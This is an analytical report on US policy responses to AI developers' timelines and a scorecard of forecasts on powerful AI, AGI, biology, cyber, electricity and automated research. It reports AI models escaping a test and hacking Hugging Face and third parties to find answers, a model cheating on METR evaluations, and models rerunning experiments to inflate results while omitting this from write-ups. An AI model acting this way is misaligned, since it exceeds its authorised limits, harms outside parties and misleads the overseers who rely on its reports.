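| Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic | Location checks on chips and new controls on parts of chip-making machines, but nothing on the H20 |
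| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Anthropic | Faster permits, federal land and a stronger grid, with no target |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI | Agencies may limit AI funding to states with burdensome rules |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Easier chip sales to friendly countries | OpenAI | A programme to export chips, models and software to allies |
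| Computing power for universities | OpenAI | Partnerships with companies instead of a legal duty |

The plan is close to what the companies wanted on several points, but that doesn't show that their comments were the reason. More than 10,000 people and organisations replied to the same request, and many must have wanted faster permits or government testing. The plan's 30 footnotes cite laws, executive orders and other government material, but no company's submission.

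The missing dates affect the order of the work more than its content. Every item in the table would be reasonable whether powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2037. But Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy actions, and none has a completion date. Officials who accepted Anthropic's deadline would presumably have worked out which actions had to be finished before January 2029. Work on a new transmission line, for example, would need to start long before work on testing guidelines.

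The White House plan also left out AI that does AI research. A month earlier, Clark had urged Congress to have the intelligence agencies find out whether Chinese systems could do it. The plan tells agencies to gather intelligence on foreign "frontier AI projects" that might affect national security, which could include automated research, but an analyst following that instruction wouldn't know to look for it in particular.

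### Officials who thought AGI was overhyped

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, was one of the plan's three signatories. On 9 August 2025, 17 days after the plan's release, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios covered the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in full in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

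Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He thought the evidence contradicted this, because the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He concluded that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

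Most of this doesn't bear on what developers had told the government. Anthropic had forecast when powerful AI might exist, not that one company would pull far ahead of the others. Five companies that were equally advanced in August 2025 might all build it in 2027. The lack of a take-off in 2025 also doesn't rule out one that begins when AI can do most AI research, and no company claimed at the time that AI could do that.

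Sacks made a better argument when he wrote that the models of August 2025 were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to choose the goal, supply the context, check the output and repeat the process. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires a system that can work by itself for days or weeks, so the models did fall short of it. Ten months later, Anthropic's own staff still found large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals. But Anthropic's earliest date was more than a year away when Sacks wrote. He seems to have recognised that the models could improve by then, because he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

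Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, was less careful and wrote on Twitter that AGI any time soon had been "disproven", according to the critical essay *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*. The essay compares this to someone who hears a warning about Covid in November 2019, knows nobody who has it by February 2020, and decides it was a false alarm. It also accuses officials of arguing deceptively by rejecting the prospect of AGI within a very narrow window, then making policy as if it were decades away.

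This criticism seems right about the formal forecasts. The earliest date any developer had given the government for powerful AI was late 2026, so nothing in 2025 could disprove it. Slow progress in 2025 might have been a good reason to doubt that date, and a disappointed official could reasonably have planned for 2032 instead of 2027. Planning as if AGI were decades away would require evidence about those later years too.

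Sacks doesn't seem to have revised his view in public. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. That August he complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Both of Sacks's remarks were about attitudes and rules, so we can infer little from them about when he expected AGI.

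### The letters of August 2026

Legislators began to demand detailed answers from developers after the incidents of July 2026. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that might have had the test answers, to look for them. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had left a test environment and hacked a third party.

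The first request came on 3 August, when Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) presents the request entirely as a response to the attack. The subcommittee had heard from Google and the industry's forum two months earlier but had not asked either for a forecast.

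A week later, 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Most were about the attack, including when the model got out, who noticed, and what it was trying to do. The members didn't ask when OpenAI expects to build AGI or automate its research. The closest was Question 7, on whether OpenAI would pursue self-improving AI before it had new guardrails. Ro Khanna signed the letter. Clark had told him the year before that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, which by then was a few months away, but the members didn't mention Clark's forecast in the letter.

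In Question 22, the signers held OpenAI to its past statements. They wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI had admitted it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy, roughly a model's ability to pursue a goal by itself over a long period, though it had promised such tests almost a year earlier. That February, it also released a model without certain safeguards on the grounds that the model lacked this autonomy. Five months later, its agents spent more than four days loose on the internet. The signers asked what OpenAI would now do to comply with its own safety framework. They could have treated the company's forecasts the same way, by quoting Altman's 2025 statement to the Senate and asking whether he was still confident, and why.

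Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline, and OpenAI replied a week late. Rep. Greg Casar told both companies, "Your response was insufficient" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Neither had released its logs, and Anthropic hadn't said how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. In his follow-up, Casar wrote that OpenAI had referred him to reports by outside investigators, who found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

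According to Casar (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both ignored the question about self-improving AI. Both companies had volunteered forecasts and had recently endorsed their employees' statement on automated research. Answering Casar would have meant committing to a condition on their research, which forecasting doesn't require.

Casar set a new deadline of 15 September but couldn't enforce it. Members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, as The Next Web pointed out, so the demand for testimony under oath depended on Speaker Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation.

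Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI, on 9 September. Three years earlier he had argued for a regulator by citing a forecast that the danger was two years away. This time he didn't need a forecast, because an attack had already happened. He cited "stunning reports of OpenAI's A.I. agents going rogue" as evidence for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits (Blumenthal (2026)).

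### The push for a select committee

The largest reaction in Congress to a claim about AI's timing followed a post on X. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, Solender reported.

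For 18 months, Anthropic had been giving the government dates for the arrival of powerful AI without any comparable response. Coxon's claim was about extinction, which is more alarming than Anthropic's "country of geniuses", and he had given up his shares in the company to make it. But it came within weeks of the hacking incidents, when members were already worried, so nobody can say how much of the reaction the warning itself caused.

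The proposals varied widely. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Republican leaders gave no sign of urgency. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

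One senior Democrat, who led their party on a committee and spoke anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. A developer that tells Congress to expect a country of geniuses next year runs the same risk, since it may persuade some members to prepare and others to stop listening. The Democrat still supported a select committee on AI, a temporary panel devoted to one subject, because it could "do that work for me".

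Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed such a committee that week, and Lieu had pitched the idea privately to House Democratic leaders. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate version on 29 September, arguing that Congress needed one panel to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. This argument for reorganising Congress does not depend on when powerful AI will arrive. Some House members privately objected that a new panel would intrude on existing committees' jurisdiction.

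*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a panel drawn from both chambers and calls the threat from automated AI research "time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". With a joint committee, the House and Senate would not need to hold separate inquiries into the same companies, though each chamber would still have to pass any bill. This proposal depends on the forecasts more than any of the others, but it came from a think tank, not a legislator.

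By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). That Congress begins in January 2027, inside the window Clark had given the House for powerful AI. A new committee would then need members, staff and hearings before it could write anything. Legislators who took Clark's date literally would have had to conclude they were starting too late. Most seem instead to have taken it as a reason to make AI a priority for next year.

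### Decisions that a forecast might have influenced

Congress seems to have passed no law whose findings cite a developer's forecast. Findings are the opening passages of a bill, where sponsors often explain why a law is needed, so they would be an obvious place to cite one. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, puts the governance of frontier AI first but has no opening list of findings. Officials may still have considered the forecasts, since a forecast can affect a decision without anyone mentioning it.

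President Biden's executive order on AI is perhaps the best candidate for a policy influenced by the forecasts. He signed it in October 2023, three months after Amodei's testimony, and it included measures against the misuse of AI in biology. However, four days before Amodei testified, Biden had already announced that he would take executive action. Anthropic might still have influenced the order, because it had already briefed government officials on its biology research and had just joined six other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House. Those officials would have seen test results along with the forecast, and the results may have worried them more than the forecast did. President Trump rescinded the order on the first day of his second term.

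In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to keep Nvidia's H20 chip out of China, and in April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. The timing suggests that Anthropic's forecasts may also have influenced this decision, but officials had been tightening chip controls since 2022. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers, a concern that doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. In July, about a week before the Action Plan came out, the government reversed itself and agreed to license the sales. Any influence the forecasts had in April was not enough to keep the restriction in place.

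The White House made a more lasting change in how it treated new models. The Action Plan had warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". A year later, Casar wrote in his letter that OpenAI was reportedly about to show the White House its most powerful model "for approval". The developers' forecasts may have prepared officials for this change. But by then models could find and exploit software flaws, and there had been an attack on another company, so officials had good reasons to look at a model before its release even if they believed none of the forecast dates.

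## Which forecasts have come true so far?

By early December 2026, developers' forecasts about coding tools, scientific discovery and cyberattacks had largely come true. Their biggest forecasts, of powerful AI and AGI, had not come true, but none was due yet. The earliest was due within weeks. Jack Clark of Anthropic had told Congress in June 2025 that extremely powerful systems would be built in "18 months or so".

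In the table below, a claim that something "may" or "could" happen gets credit if the event has happened. If it hasn't, the claim is marked untestable as worded, because no outcome could prove it false.

| Claim | Due | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 10 to 100 years (Brockman, 2016) | November 2026 to November 2116 | Still open | The range began on 30 November |
| Computing power for AI to grow substantially for at least five more years (Brockman, 2018) | 2023 | Met | By Amodei's 2023 figures it was still growing at least threefold a year |
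| AI may supply every missing step in a biological attack (Amodei, 2023) | July 2026 | Untestable as worded | "May", and a condition about safeguards |
| Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027 (Anthropic, March 2025) | None | Untestable as worded | Gives only an earliest date |
| Powerful AI in "18 months or so" (Clark, June 2025) | About December 2026 | Still open, likely to be missed | No known system has all four properties |
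| Powerful AI "arrives" in late 2026 or early 2027 (Clark, June 2025) | About March 2027 | Still open | As above |
| Powerful AI expected in 2026 or 2027 (Clark, September 2025) | December 2027 | Still open | As above |
| Powerful AI "will be built" under Trump (Anthropic, March and December 2025) | January 2029 | Still open | Two years left |
| AGI under Trump (Altman, May 2025) | January 2029 | Still open | Depends on the definition |
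| Dramatic advances in biology and cyber (Anthropic, March 2025) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Met for cyber, still open for biology | AI finds serious software flaws in bulk |
| Broad, visible economic effects begin (Anthropic, March 2025) | 2025 | Partly met | Clear in software, less so elsewhere |
| Tools for sophisticated software engineering, and agents (Altman, May 2025) | December 2025 | Met | OpenAI released both |
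| Those agents "will be super assistants" in every industry (Altman, May 2025) | December 2025 | Partly met | Useful, but unreliable at much office work |
| A wave of scientific breakthroughs (Altman, May 2025) | 2026 | Partly met | The clearest ones were in mathematics |
| AI "begins unlocking breakthroughs" in science (Park, December 2025) | 2026 | Met | Proofs of famous conjectures |
| Robots raise productivity (Altman, May 2025) | 2027 | Untestable as worded | "Could" |
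| AI beats people at new benchmarks within one to two years (OpenAI, March 2025) | "The near future" | Met so far | Two prominent benchmarks fit |
| Five gigawatts to train one model (Anthropic, March 2025) | 2027 | Still open, likely to be missed | The largest data centre draws under one |
| The AI industry needs 50 gigawatts (Clark, June 2025) | 2027 | Untestable as worded | A need can go unmet without being wrong |
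| First $1 trillion of AI infrastructure adds over 5% to GDP growth (OpenAI, October 2025) | Three years | Untestable as worded | "Could", with no starting date |
| Companies "could be close" to automating research (employees' letter, July 2026) | None | Untestable as worded | "Could", and "close" is undefined |

### Powerful AI, one property at a time

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires a single system to have all four properties. No publicly known system has them all, but AI has improved a lot on each since March 2025.

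The hardest forecast to meet is that AI will match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but AI has now proved theorems that would win a person the field's highest honours. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Later that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected closer to n^2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

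This evidence covers mathematics and part of computer science, two of the four fields Anthropic named. The evidence for biology and engineering is much thinner. People had also posed all three problems long ago, and a computer can check a proof line by line. But a biologist usually has to work out which question is worth asking, then wait for cells to grow. So this property is partly met, and it is unclear how soon success in mathematics will spread to subjects where answers are harder to check.

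AI systems nearly have the second property, the ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work. Since 2025, developers have sold agents that browse the web and control a mouse and keyboard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists models for text, audio, video and music, including Gemini Omni, which the company advertises as able to "create anything from anything". But several of these are separate products, and Anthropic's definition describes one system that does everything.

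Forecasts that AI will work alone for hours, days or weeks are harder to score. The usual evidence is a model's time horizon, METR's term for the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Clark's newsletter Import AI, gives the best model's horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. Anthropic reported that METR then found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

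The measurements have since become much less useful. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. R&D World reported that discarding the cheating attempts gave a horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours (under two working days) to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR didn't consider the figure robust. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

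A time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works, because a model may finish a 12-hour task in one hour. Better evidence that AI can work for days comes from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, which in early November proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). But Anthropic's definition also requires AI to behave like "a highly capable employee", and agents that worked for days on less well-defined research this year ignored instructions and left much of their budget unspent. AI therefore has this property for some well-defined problems, but not yet in general.

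The evidence on laboratory equipment and robots is thin. R&D World ran a headline on Anthropic's claim that Claude can now run science experiments as well as plan them, and Google DeepMind offers a specialised robotics model. Anthropic forecast only an "ability to interface" with machines, so a model that sends correct commands to one pipetting robot arguably qualifies, even if it could not run a factory. This forecast is best scored as partly met.

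Clark's 18 months end on 25 December. His "or so" allows a few more weeks, but a system would have to improve a great deal at biology, engineering and open-ended work by then for his forecast to come true. Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model that isn't public, so a developer might already have powerful AI without having announced it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell by the deadline whether his forecast was right.

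### How one hedge changes the score

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and told the public it expected that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If nobody has built powerful AI by January 2028, the public forecast will have missed by most of a year, but the White House forecast still can't be shown wrong, because it gave only the earliest time that powerful AI might emerge. If powerful AI arrives in February 2027, Anthropic can claim that both forecasts were right.

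A forecast that says only that powerful AI "could" arrive by a certain date avoids a penalty whether or not it arrives. Stating a probability would remove this advantage, because the forecast could then be scored. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose "could" had meant 20 percent by spring 2027 and "expect" had meant 60 percent. If powerful AI didn't arrive by then, the "could" forecast would score better than the "expect" forecast, with 0.04 against 0.36. If it did arrive, the "could" forecast would score worse, with 0.64 against 0.16.

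### AGI by January 2029

One could argue that the models of late 2026 already meet the loose definition of AGI that Altman gave the Senate. They solve math problems that the best mathematicians could not, write most of the code at leading AI companies and find software flaws faster than experts.

Current AI models clearly don't meet the definition OpenAI gave the House in 2018, which required systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked them by the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the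 six models tested, including the successors to those two, met the standard expected of an employee.

Epoch AI is one small research organisation, so its tasks are weak evidence of how well AI can do nursing or construction. AI probably does better on them than it would on work in general, since most of Epoch's work happens on a computer.

Google's leaders also describe AGI as still to come. In August they signalled that it was "within reach", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). On the looser definition, Altman's forecast is likely to come true well before January 2029, if it hasn't already. On the stricter one, AI would have to go from failing an employer's standard at one research group to beating people at most paid work in just over two years. That is possible at the recent pace, but senators who used Altman's words to judge his forecast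 would be judging a very different claim.

### Altman's forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2027

OpenAI released the products it had promised for 2025. Codex, a coding agent, came out eight days after the May hearing, and ChatGPT agent, which can use websites to make bookings, followed in July. By the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks that take a person about six hours, but only in about half of its attempts. Companies also relied on such tools from several developers. The Decoder reported that AI generated half of Google's new code by autumn 2025, up from a quarter a year earlier, and that the share later reached 75 percent.

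The claim that these agents "will be super assistants" in every industry was too strong for 2025. Hong and colleagues wrote that in February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over his work to AI, and it failed every task he gave it. Altman promised only that agents would "collaborate" with workers, which is easier than replacing them. Many people did find the agents helpful, but the agents needed constant checking.

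Anthropic's forecast that AI's economic effects would become broad and visible from 2025 has much the same problem. The effects are obvious in software. According to Anthropic, GitHub, where programmers store and share code, recorded about a billion changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, which is about 14 times the 2025 rate. Hong and colleagues think AI's impact on the rest of the economy has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

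Altman told senators that in 2026 AI "may" unlock scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments in climate, health and national security. Breakthroughs did come, but he seems to have been wrong about which fields they would start in. The clearest ones were mathematical proofs, which need no experiments and don't bear directly on the climate or health.

Park's version, which OpenAI sent to the White House in December 2025, did better because it didn't restrict the breakthroughs to particular fields. It was also bolder than OpenAI's public forecast from the month before, which was for only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Park's version came true when OpenAI's own models proved the local smoothing conjecture 11 months later.

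Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering within two to three years. The October and November proofs came a few months after that period ended. That is a small error for a forecast made when the best models could barely do school mathematics, but the forecast still looks premature for much of science.

Altman's forecast that robots "could" bring productivity gains to the physical world in 2027 can't be scored yet and will be hard to score later. He can call it a success if robots stack shelves in a few hundred warehouses by December 2027, but the word "could" means the forecast won't have been wrong if they don't.

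Altman and Lehane also told the government that AI was overtaking people at new benchmarks within one to two years. Results on two well-known tests fit this claim. Anthropic reported that scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. It also reported that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20 percent to near the maximum in 15 months. Anthropic chose which tests to mention, so these results don't show how quickly scores rise on a typical benchmark.

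Independent evidence supports the broader claim that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration could be a one-off jump from a new method, which wouldn't support a forecast of ever faster progress.

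### Biology and cyberattacks

The three-year period in Amodei's biology forecast ended on 25 July 2026. Sixteen days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company was treating all three models in its new family as "High capability" in biological and chemical risk. In OpenAI's safety framework, that level roughly means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The three models include Luna, the cheapest, so the concern was no longer confined to the largest models.

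Earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help.

Both companies acted cautiously because they couldn't prove their models were safe. Neither decision shows that a model can supply every missing step, and an attacker needs laboratory practice and materials as well as written instructions. The safety reports suggest that Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed. They can't show whether his forecast was correct, because he warned of what might happen without guardrails, and the leading developers put guardrails in place.

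The forecast about cyberattacks has held up much better. Anthropic expected dramatic advances within two to four years of March 2025, and they came after barely a year. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to protect important software, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. By then the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough. OpenAI also rated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity.

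### Electricity

The forecast most likely to fail is Anthropic's projection that training a single model would require about five gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest operating site in September 2026, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts, or 19 percent of five gigawatts.

The two figures aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI counted only computing equipment, so its figure leaves out cooling. Anthropic also referred to "networked computing clusters", so a developer could combine several sites. But a developer rarely devotes a whole site to one training run.

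The projection is behind schedule. A rough estimate of the delay assumes that one run could use all of Colossus 2, and that the power available for the largest run then grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, the range Epoch AI expected for training runs. On those assumptions, the largest run would draw about 2.5 to 3.6 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and reach five gigawatts between spring and autumn 2028.

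That is close to Anthropic's revised estimate of July 2025, which moved the date for five gigawatts to 2028. Its first estimate seems to have been about a year too early, and Anthropic corrected most of the error within four months. But officials who read only the March submission would still have the old date.

### Has AI started to automate AI research?

Developers gave the US government no date for automated research, so there is no formal forecast to check. Executives have publicly implied 2027 or 2028, according to TNW. Evidence from 2026 still helps in judging those dates and the employees' claim that their companies "could be close".

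In the most direct test, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better way of refining a trained model. Epoch AI then compared their inventions with a method that humans had recently developed and the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. That figure accounts for the method slowing training; without this correction, it is 35 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

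Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A company that used a model like this for research would need people to check all of the model's work, which would remove much of the benefit.

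The comparison is harsher than it looks, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Most research ideas fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have scored close to zero. But newer models still failed to match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without crediting its source. Coming up with ideas is therefore not the models' only difficulty.

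In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a second team (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce a whole paper. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

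The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors took, then tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and dismissed them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers had warned them about many of the faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

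Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

AI does speed up people who already know what they want. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out only months apart. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But somebody else had chosen the task and the measure of success, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents couldn't do that part of research.

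In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

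On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and linked it to the faster pace of releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The conflict is partly about wording. Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant AI that helps to write code, design experiments and analyse tests for the next model, according to *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the interview. He added that people would keep overseeing the process. Such help is compatible with the report's finding that AI had automated some components, and it falls well short of AI building its own successors. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster over a year.

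But the two accounts disagree about what caused the recent gains. The October report credits computing power and investment, while Kavukcuoglu gave a large share of the credit to AI. The report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements and Google wrote it to assess risk, whereas an interview with a lab's chief also promotes the lab. Google could have found a real speed-up in the weeks between the report and the interview, but it would need to publish new measurements to show that.
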